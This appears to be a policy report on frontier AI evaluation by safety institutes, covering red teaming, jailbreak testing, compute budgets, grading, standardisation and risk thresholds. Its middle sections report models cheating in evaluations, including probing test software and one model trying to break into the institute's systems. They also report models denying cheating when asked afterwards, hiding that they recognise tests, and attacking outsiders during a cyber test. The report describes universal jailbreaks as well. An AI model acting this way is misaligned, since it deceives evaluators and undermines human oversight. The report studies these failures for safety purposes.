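Automated tests find only what their designers thought to ask about. In expert red teaming, specialists talk to the model directly and follow up whatever looks promising. AISI lets experts explore a model with only a broad goal, and also has them work through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, to see how much the model helps with each.

The results depend on the expert's judgement, and usually on a comparison with what that person knows about the field. This is AISI's best method for noticing a danger that is missing from the threat model. It is poor at measuring how common the danger is, because AISI usually tests each scenario only once, whereas it repeated most of the automated tasks in the Trends Report ten times for each model. Although one alarming conversation proves that a model can give a dangerous answer, one harmless conversation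 is weak evidence that it can't, because a model can answer the same request differently on different days.

### Human uplift studies

An uplift study measures how well people perform a task with the model's help, rather than how well the model performs alone. One group uses the model, another uses existing tools such as internet search, and the researchers compare their results. The task is again a harmless proxy. These studies need so much time and careful design that AISI cannot run one for every worrying ability.

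In the Trends Report's best-documented result, people with no scientific background wrote instructions for a virology procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 54% of the AI group did, with a range of 41% to 66% across the interval. That would be a large effect, but it would make success about 2.7 times as likely, not 4.7 times.

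This is stronger evidence about misuse than any test score, because it measures what the model adds for the people of most concern. But it covers only the writing, which may not be the step that stops most people. AISI also reported that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard tasks in a real laboratory, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Determined people may both ask more questions and do better work, which could explain the link with heavier use.

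The same kind of experiment can also reduce concern about a risk. AISI found that larger models were better at changing people's political views in conversation, and that further training for persuasion made them better still. But when it compared people who researched political questions with a chatbot to people who used internet search, both groups gained accurate beliefs and lost false ones to almost the same extent. In that setting, the ability to persuade had not led to the feared harm, though AISI noted that other studies had found otherwise.

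### Tests of safeguards

The capability tests on the strongest American models ran with safeguards off, so they don't show what a user of the public version could obtain. To find out, AISI's experts pose as attackers and look for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to break its developer's rules. The most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of malicious request. AISI compares the jailbroken model's answers with those of a similarly capable model that has no safeguards, and records how many hours of expert work the attack took.

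By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, though some took much longer than others. For two models released six months apart, it took ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the other's. The ten-minute attack was already public, while the longer one required a new method. Safeguards against other kinds of harmful request were often much weaker, even on the same model.

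More capable models did not reliably have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributed the differences mostly to how much work companies had put into their defences.

A successful jailbreak shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, but the model's answer may still be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. If the experts fail, their failure shows only that the safeguards withstood those particular people for the hours they spent. Counting hours may also become less informative as attackers automate the work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

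UK AISI and CAISI did not need such techniques with Kimi K3. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. Stronger safeguards would have offered limited protection anyway once Moonshot published the weights, because people who download a model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitoring.

### Three tiers of testing

AISI cannot run every test on every model, particularly when a company is about to release one. In 2024 it was piloting a three-tier system in which it ran slower tests if quick ones gave worrying or surprising results.

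| Tier | Methods | Time | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting | The starting point |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks | Light tests suggest a relevant gain over the best earlier models in an area of concern |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks | A large jump in ability, or worrying results at the standard tier |

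AISI described this as the ideal it was working towards. Because a model moves up when it improves on earlier ones, the system works only if AISI examined those earlier models thoroughly. The times also exclude test preparation. AISI designs its tests and reviews a draft of the report before it gets access to the model. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI then tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days.

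In 2024, researchers did not yet know whether light tests could replace intensive ones. AISI worried most that a light test would clear a dangerous model (a false negative). If light tests reliably caught every dangerous model, AISI could skip most of the intensive testing.

The published results suggest that cheap tests are better at ranking models than at ruling out a danger. Mythos Preview led AISI's comparisons on both the single cyber tasks and the range. Kimi K3's results are more worrying, because it never managed to run its own code on the target in ExploitBench, yet it took over the whole simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The results are consistent, since ExploitBench targets Chrome, which is much harder to attack than a network with a planted weakness. But a tester who required Kimi K3 to run its own code in ExploitBench before testing it further would have stopped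 too early and broken the American draft's rule about proxies.

When the Trends Report appeared, models did far better than people with doctorates on written biology questions, but they still could not complete the design of a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the pieces but often put them together in the wrong order. A tester who relied on the written questions would have overestimated their practical ability.

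### From measuring an ability to vouching for safety

In 2024, AISI refused to certify models, saying the science was too young. It has kept most of that caution in its later publications. In the Trends Report, AISI acknowledged that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often lacks the access needed to train them further and does not build a scaffold for every model. In May 2026, AISI wrote that its evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular capability threshold, or how well the measured abilities would work against defended real-world systems.

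By December, AISI was willing to say that the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability, as Constantin reported. Testers can confirm that a model has an ability by watching it succeed, but to confirm that it lacks one they must rule out success with better scaffolds, more computation or more skilful users. AISI's published cyber results from 2026 include no finding that a model lacks an ability. Even for Kimi K3, the two institutes wrote only that it performed "significantly below" the leading models.

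## Standardisation: when two test results can be compared

AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 below the leading American models by comparing scores. Such a comparison can mislead even if nobody makes a mistake, because one model may have had a larger computing budget, more attempts at each task, or testers who spent longer finding prompts that suited it. Standardisation means agreeing on how to run and report a test, so that a difference between two results comes from the models rather than from how they were tested.

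Evaluators can standardise some parts of a test but not others. Two institutes might use the same software with different tasks, or the same tasks with different time limits. The table lists five levels of agreement.

| Level | What evaluators share | Where the institutes stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A program for running tests and keeping records | Well advanced: AISI's toolkit is free, and other governments use it |
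| Tasks | The same questions or simulated networks | Partial: public benchmarks are open to everyone, but the most sensitive tests stay private |
| Procedure | Rules on prompts, attempts, computing budgets and grading | Joint guidance for automated tests of models, with agents to follow |
| Reporting | The same facts about every test | Agreed principles, but no agreed template |
| Formal technical standards | A text adopted by a standards organisation | An American outline from 2025 |

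### Inspect and the Engineering Playbook

AISI released Inspect, its toolkit for testing models, as open-source software in May 2024. Testers can use it to write multi-step tests, run them on models from different companies, score the results and keep detailed logs. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, holds more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and other abilities. According to AISI, other government institutions have adopted the toolkit and METR has built its evaluation platform on it. Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months.

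A toolkit like this needs a lot of supporting infrastructure, which most teams had been building from scratch. So in June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a free guide with code for the parts it can share. The guide has five layers: Evaluate, the testing framework; Isolate, which covers safe places to run untrusted code; Connect, which manages and audits calls to model providers; Run, which covers researchers' machines and data; and Scale, which covers the supercomputing needed to host the largest open-weight models.

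Common software prevents some programming errors and makes a test easier to repeat. But it does little to standardise the choices testers make, such as how many attempts to allow, so the institutes also needed a common procedure for them.

### From joint tests to joint guidance

The British and American institutes began by jointly testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024. The o1 report by US AISI (2024), as CAISI was then known, has sections on the agent's design, the number of attempts and their cost, the model's settings, how uncertainty is presented and how transcripts were reviewed. A reader comparing agent scores today still needs most of those facts. The American cyber tests, which were based on a set of tasks called Cybench, had their own methodology section, so the institutes could test a model jointly without using a single method.

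In July 2025 the Network ran a larger exercise on agents, led by the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) states that the exercise aimed to develop better, shared methods for testing agents.

Members met again in San Diego that December, and in February 2026 they published what they had agreed. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* contains eight areas of consensus:

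- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it.
- They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use.
- They should check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
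- They should state uncertainty and make test conditions realistic.
- They should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently in each.

Two institutes could follow all eight and still produce scores that cannot be compared, because none of the eight fixes a number of attempts or a budget. Members also left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a risk model, what to prioritise with limited resources, what to keep secret, how to test whole AI systems, and how flexible a report template should be. The template matters a great deal for comparison, because a reader can allow for a difference in method only if both reports describe the methods used.

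The Network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, gave much more detail in its first best practice document in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to choose an objective, define the ability to measure, pick existing benchmarks, design the procedure, draw out the model's ability, and run and debug the test. It recommends established software such as Inspect or Moonshot, a Singaporean toolkit unrelated to the maker of Kimi K3.

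The guidance is narrow in scope and leaves out agents, red teaming, tests of safeguards, uplift studies, tests of what a model tends to do, and the interpretation of results. Most of the institutes' alarming findings come from these kinds of tests, especially the simulated cyberattacks, so the Network has agreed on procedure for lower-stakes testing. It plans to cover agents next.

Members have published their own answers to some of the open questions. The AI Security Institute reported that France's institute advised evaluators to ask first what decision a result will inform and which results would change that decision. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing finished applications, since those are what people use. Canada's institute argued for publishing an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding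 sensitive datasets and jailbreak details.

### CAISI's guidance and the outline of a standard

The Network built its document on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI published on 30 January 2026. The draft is voluntary and covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agent systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The last part fills a gap in the Network's guidance. CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at companies that build, use or test AI, and expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

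Another NIST draft, from August 2026, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital and a bank need to know different things about a model, but if each designs its own assessment, their results will be hard to compare. The draft therefore conflicts with the idea of a common test.

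The closest thing to a formal standard is an outline NIST released in 2025. The final text would be an overarching framework that fits with the standards of the international bodies ISO and IEC. NIST put specific testing methods in an appendix, "given their diversity and, in some cases, lack of maturity". A standard built on this outline would guide evaluators in planning a test but would not specify the test itself.

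### The computing budget

The amount of computation a model may use during a test strongly affects its score. Testers usually count it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and set a limit to keep tests affordable and comparable. These limits used to matter little. The AI Security Institute explained that many models got stuck early on, so a larger budget mostly made the test more expensive.

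*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) checked whether that was still true. The main experiment covered six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made ten runs at every task, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens and up to 999 submissions. In half of the runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was right or, on the medical benchmark, received a partial score. The budget for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was 5 million tokens, compared with the usual published budget of 64,000. The researchers also reused results from two of AISI's cyber tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

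The larger budgets made a big difference on most of the tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks. Performance rose by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, although the budget for Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed the simulated network The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. On the medical benchmark, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

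The effect on forecasts is just as large. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, using tests with 2.5 million tokens per task. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increases the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time from roughly two hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a doubling that takes five months at the smaller budget would take about three.

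A small token budget makes a comparison unfair even when every model gets the same one. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI's fitted curves imply that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra computation than older ones, so a low limit hides part of their advantage.

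A very large budget can make a model look more capable than it would be in practice. McFadyen and colleagues point out that few real tasks allow 999 answers with immediate marking, and that low-budget results help show what attackers with few resources could do. They recommend reporting a curve of scores across budgets and comparing models at the same points on it. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative" one by checking whether more computation still lets a model complete harder tasks. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

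### How hard the tester tries

The most useful distinction NAAIMES draws is between producing answers and grading them. It wants evaluators always to use the same grading criteria and graders, but how they get the answers depends on the purpose of the test. Using the same prompt for every model is right for some comparisons, but if the prompt works badly on one model, the result is weak evidence of what that model could do. Tailoring the prompt to each model solves this problem, but the score then depends partly on the tester's skill and patience, as AISI found when it improved the scaffold around one model.

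Effort can also inflate a score. A tester who keeps adjusting prompts until the model does well on particular questions may end up with prompts that work only for those questions. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

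Under that advice, the published score on a 100-question benchmark would rest on only 20 to 30 questions, and a result of 60% on 25 questions has a margin of error of almost 20 points either way. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that large question sets don't need such a large share for tuning. Testers using smaller specialist sets may have to choose between a biased score and an imprecise one.

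Results also depend on less visible choices. Companies that host the same model can set different limits on how much text it can process at once, or run it in a compressed form that performs worse. Testers also count success in different ways, so the same model can get different scores that are all correct. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt and gets five attempts. Its average score is 20%, but it scores 67% if one success in five is enough and 6% if the tester requires at least three.

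### Unreliable graders

AI models that mark open-ended answers make mistakes. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model that gets 60% of the questions right would score 56%, and one that gets 20% right would score 22%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 34, even though the grader's error rates are the same for both models.

Using the same grader everywhere therefore makes scores more comparable but not more accurate. NAAIMES asks evaluators to check automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests using several graders and measuring how often they agree. In 2025 AISI published a statistical framework for estimating a grader's reliability and answering the study's main question in the same analysis. NAAIMES also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily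 instead of what they meant to measure.

A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. AISI staff reviewed 6,390 test transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faults in tool use. An automatic score would count both as failures, so two institutes with different tools could get different scores from the same model. Reading the transcripts is slow, but it is the most direct way to find out why a run failed.

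### Cheating

A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The models looked up solutions on the internet, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. AISI does not assume intent to deceive.

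All five models in the analysis tried to cheat in some test runs without being prompted. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these rates as minimums because the AI monitor it used to find the attempts may have missed some. More capable models did not cheat more often. On one task that AISI had set up wrongly and nobody could solve, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

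When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge none of those results includes a successful cheat. That assurance depends on reviewers spotting every cheat, which AISI expects to become harder as models improve.

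Cheating affects comparisons even after an evaluator has caught it, because one evaluator may count the run as a failure, another may discard it, and a third may repeat it with the loophole closed. When more than a tenth of runs are in question, those choices can change a ranking. AISI noted that cheating had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. NAAIMES recommends switching off internet access unless a test needs it. That would prevent some cheating but also make a cyber test less realistic.

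### Models that recognise a test

Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under evaluation. It matters most when testers want to know what a model tends to do, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Test awareness has become very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a British test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

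Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but the two results cannot be compared. Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internal workings, and counted only transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice the model made. The earlier Opus 5.5 scored 36% on the same measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. This is a strong criticism, because without such an estimate nobody knows how far to correct the result.

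Models may also suspect they are being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that in AISI's tests Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Yet it disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any awareness that a model states, and adds that a model may be aware without stating it. Measuring unstated awareness is still an open research problem.

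In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They recreated the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a cyber test, and found that the model often decided its targets were simulated for unsound reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Good behaviour deserves much less weight when the model has recognised that it is in a test.

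### How much of a difference is chance

Two runs of the same test on the same model can give different scores by chance. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If those questions are a sample of the many the tester could have asked, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Asking each question ten times produces 1,000 answers, but treating them as answers to 1,000 different questions would give an interval of 57% to 63%, which is too narrow because ten attempts at one question mostly show how the model does on that question.

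AISI's HiBayES, released in 2025, deals with this through hierarchical Bayesian modelling. It groups attempts under questions and questions under subjects, then estimates how much the results vary at each level. CAISI and another NIST laboratory published a similar approach in February 2026 and tried it on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. NIST found that this approach measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods and also estimated how hard each question was. ExecutiveGov noted that the advantage depends on choosing a suitable statistical model.

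More runs reduce the uncertainty about a model's performance on a given task, but they cost money, especially with budgets of millions of tokens. AISI's optstop, an open-source tool from 2026, continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they have become precise or stable.

Small samples are a particular problem for the most realistic tests. The older version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and the newer version in six of ten. Standard confidence intervals for those results run from 7% to 65% and from 26% to 88%, so chance could explain the whole difference. The newer version may well be better, but 20 runs are too few to show it.

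### The case for common tests and the main objection

Common tests most help people who rely on test results but cannot run the tests themselves. A minister who wants to know whether this year's models are more dangerous than last year's needs the same measure for both. A company's claims are easier to check if an outsider can repeat its test. Small evaluators don't have to invent their own methods, and the Network wrote its guidance partly for them. Regulators also have an interest in common tests. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be reproducible.

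The main objection is that a fixed public test does not stay useful for long. Models outgrow it, and once the leading ones all score near the top, the test no longer separates them. A developer may also train a model on the questions, perhaps by accident, which raises its score without a matching rise in ability. Keeping the test secret helps only with this second problem. The newest models outgrew AISI's Zero Energy network even though it was not a public benchmark.

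In July 2026, NIST responded to the training problem by launching a programme that tests models on data they have not seen before. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that handle both images and text. However, outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes. The Canadian institute's proposal to publish the method and withhold the sensitive data is a reasonable compromise, though readers still have to trust the evaluator about the questions.

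When models outgrow a test, evaluators can replace the tasks while keeping the procedure and reporting standardised. NAAIMES asks evaluators to label each version of a test so that nobody mistakes a score on a new version for a score on the old one. To relate scores on the two versions, an evaluator can run older models on the new tasks. AISI did something similar in 2024, periodically running its tests on publicly available models to establish baselines. Replacing the tasks is probably the better approach for frontier models, because their abilities change too fast for any fixed set. It takes more work, since evaluators must retest old models for every new test, and it works only while those models remain available.

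## Compute, capability and risk thresholds told apart

Two institutes could get the same score from the same model and still disagree about whether it was dangerous, so someone has to decide which scores are too high, preferably before seeing any. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "threshold" to mean a value, chosen in advance, above which a developer needs further safety measures. A compute threshold is set in terms of the computation used in training, a capability threshold in terms of what the model can do, and a risk threshold in terms of the probability and severity of harm.

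People often confuse compute, capability and risk thresholds. In 2023, for example, OpenAI used the term "risk thresholds" for thresholds based on model capabilities. Training compute is the easiest of the three to measure but the poorest guide to harm, because it only roughly predicts capability, which in turn only roughly predicts harm. Everyone wants to limit risk, but nobody can yet measure it well.

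| Threshold | Published example | Earliest use | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | EU AI Act: more than 10²⁵ training operations | Before training starts | A dangerous model needs less computation than lawmakers assumed |
| Capability | Anthropic: significant help with weapons of mass destruction for people with basic technical training | Once there is a partly trained model to test | Testers miss the ability, or the ability adds little danger |
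| Risk | US aviation: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours | Whenever someone can estimate the risk | The estimate is wrong or biased |

### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model and its hardware secure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and required less of developers. They had to notify the government before they built such a model, report who held its weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests. President Trump has since rescinded the order.

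Developers can forecast a model's training compute before training, because they know roughly how many chips they will use and for how long. A regulator can therefore learn which models to watch before there is anything to test.

A compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. In a public consultation reported in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 25 of 45 participants called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. One participant warned that a low threshold would put too many models under scrutiny, while a high one would cover so few that it became "a decorative measure". Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs, which can determine whether it completes a cyber task.

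Schuett and colleagues also surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024. The experts were most divided over whether some thresholds should use training compute, but they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. Private-sector respondents showed little support even for using compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny, averaging −0.17 on a scale from −2 to 2, while everyone else averaged 0.79.

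Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter. That seems right, provided the threshold is set cautiously low. A threshold that is too high could let a dangerous model escape outside scrutiny, which is worse than making the developer of a harmless model do some extra tests and paperwork.

### Capability thresholds

Anthropic set one of its capability thresholds at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the published policies of twelve companies, quotes this threshold from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. When a model reaches it, Anthropic must raise its protections to a matching standard. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), recent models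 crossed thresholds for these weapons and triggered stronger protections under their developers' own rules.

Experts define "capability threshold" differently. Schuett and colleagues defined it by a model's abilities together with adequate safeguards, and noted that others mean the abilities alone. Under the first definition, a developer can bring a model back below the threshold by improving its safeguards. Under the second, which matches AISI's usage, the model stays above the threshold, and safeguards are the response to crossing it. In the survey, a "red line" is an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

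Testers need at least a partly trained model, so a capability threshold applies later than a compute threshold, though still before release. A capability threshold fails if the tests fail, for instance because weak elicitation hides an ability. It can also fail when the tests are accurate. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk depends on how many malicious people there are, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. A model can therefore become more dangerous without gaining abilities or crossing the threshold.

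### Risk thresholds

For AI, a risk threshold might limit how much a model may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues give this example with letters in place of numbers. Examples with actual numbers have to come from other industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

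Such a number means little unless we know which harms it covers, over what period and in what area. US regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main hazards of a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The overall limit barely changed, since the old limits added up to 90 in a million, even though the new figure is more than three times each old one.

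Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk rather than the total. They would measure that increase in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks kills far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A company can compare its estimate of a model's risk with a risk threshold before training the model, before releasing it or at any later time. The estimate can change even if the model doesn't, because attackers and defences change.

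### Using risk to place the capability line

Koessler and colleagues start from the decisions companies make. A few of these, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, could account for much of the danger, and whoever makes them accepts some risk. A company might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that an attacker obtains a biological weapon, even if no one there has calculated it. In 2024 companies did not appear to have clear limits on how much risk they would take.

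Their next premise is that a model's capabilities are only a proxy for risk. When companies set capability thresholds, they seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was. This approach can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences. It can also lead a company to accept far more risk from one capability than from another without noticing.

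A limit on harm itself would avoid both problems. It would use the same unit, such as deaths or money lost, for cyberattacks and weapons. Companies would have to act on their estimates and could not decide what is acceptable after seeing the results. Developers could still look for better safeguards, because the limit would not prescribe any. Koessler and colleagues concede that the common unit is a weaker argument than it looks, since a company could compare its risks consistently without setting a threshold.

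*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that estimates of AI risk are much less reliable than capability tests. It therefore recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do. If risk estimates improve, companies could use risk thresholds more directly.

A company needs a risk model to turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does £1 billion of damage. Suppose also that 50 groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the AI model. The chance that at least one group succeeds is then about 0.5%, so the limit is 0.6%. The AI model would reach that limit if it raised every group's chance by a fifth, so the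 capability threshold should be set at the level of ability that gives this much help. If safeguards kept half the groups from using the model, it could raise the other groups' chances by two-fifths before the total reached 0.6%.

With ten groups instead of 50, the same limit would allow the model to double each group's chance. A mistake about the number of attackers therefore changes the capability threshold a great deal. This is the main weakness of the proposal, since using an unreliable estimate to set the threshold does not make the estimate more reliable. Koessler and colleagues accept this and say that a risk threshold should inform, but not determine, the capability threshold. Their indirect method does at least allow a company to make the estimate, and outsiders to criticise it, before a finished product is waiting for release.

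They also answer objections that would remain even with better estimates. One objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has countless effects that its developer cannot foresee and should not have to prevent. They reply that courts already deal with this problem, because causing a harm is not enough for liability, and that regulators would similarly have to specify which effects count. They consider a limit most justified where a single event does large-scale damage and no other company stands between the developer and the harm.

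Another objection is that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to underestimate risk. Regulators could check the estimates, or require companies to split a risk into steps and have a different assessor estimate each one. Choosing an acceptable level of harm is also morally difficult, but companies already make that choice implicitly with every release.

Companies may not welcome the proposal. When Schuett and colleagues surveyed people on whether capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds, respondents from the private sector averaged −0.08 and everyone else averaged 0.70. Schuett also helped write the proposal, and the survey may have encouraged support for thresholds in general because it had no question about whether they were appropriate at all. But that would not explain the gap between the two groups.

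*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian networks to estimate risk. These networks calculate how evidence about one event changes the probability of others.

### The promises made in Seoul

The UK government's paper for the 2023 summit recommended that companies use risk thresholds but, as Koessler and colleagues noted, gave only high-level guidance. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to "set out thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment setting or other factors. A company could therefore keep its promise without stating an acceptable probability of harm.

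Governments made a vaguer promise in their ministerial statement, which included an intention to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without appropriate safeguards. The AI Security Institute wrote that 27 countries and the EU had recognised at the summit that governments have a significant role in identifying these thresholds.

Four more companies later joined the original 16 signatories, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). METR's count of 20 signatories implies that eight had not. Z.ai makes GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Kimi K3 overtook at cyber tasks.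 DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the commitments nor published a policy.

### What the institutes have published

AISI described its own plan for capability thresholds five months after the Seoul summit. It intended to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and to "clearly define in advance which evaluation results we would consider above the threshold". Test results would then help correct the risk models, which would in turn help improve the tests.

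Suppose a cyber threshold were defined as taking over the simulated network The Last Ones in at least five of ten attempts. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded three times and would have stayed below the threshold, while the newer version succeeded six times and would have crossed it. But chance could explain that difference, so the definition would need more attempts. It would also need a fixed token budget and a rule for runs in which the model cheated.

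The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not seem to have published a threshold of this kind. None of the posts it listed between October 2024 and late October 2026 has a title announcing a capability or risk threshold. Titles are weak evidence, since a threshold could appear in a post about something else, but AISI would probably have announced a finished one. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified a similar gap. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework, and the first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

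AISI has no published threshold of its own, and it interpreted the Zero Energy results using OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. In the policy that METR quotes, OpenAI reserves this level for abilities that could create an unprecedented way of causing severe harm, and requires safeguards even while the model is in development. AISI's results made OpenAI's assessment of its own models more credible, but OpenAI had set the threshold.

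The EU also leaves capability thresholds to companies. Its legislators set the compute threshold, but under the code of practice for general-purpose AI, each signatory defines its own tiers of risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, though companies may add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories then send their policies to the EU AI Office. California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

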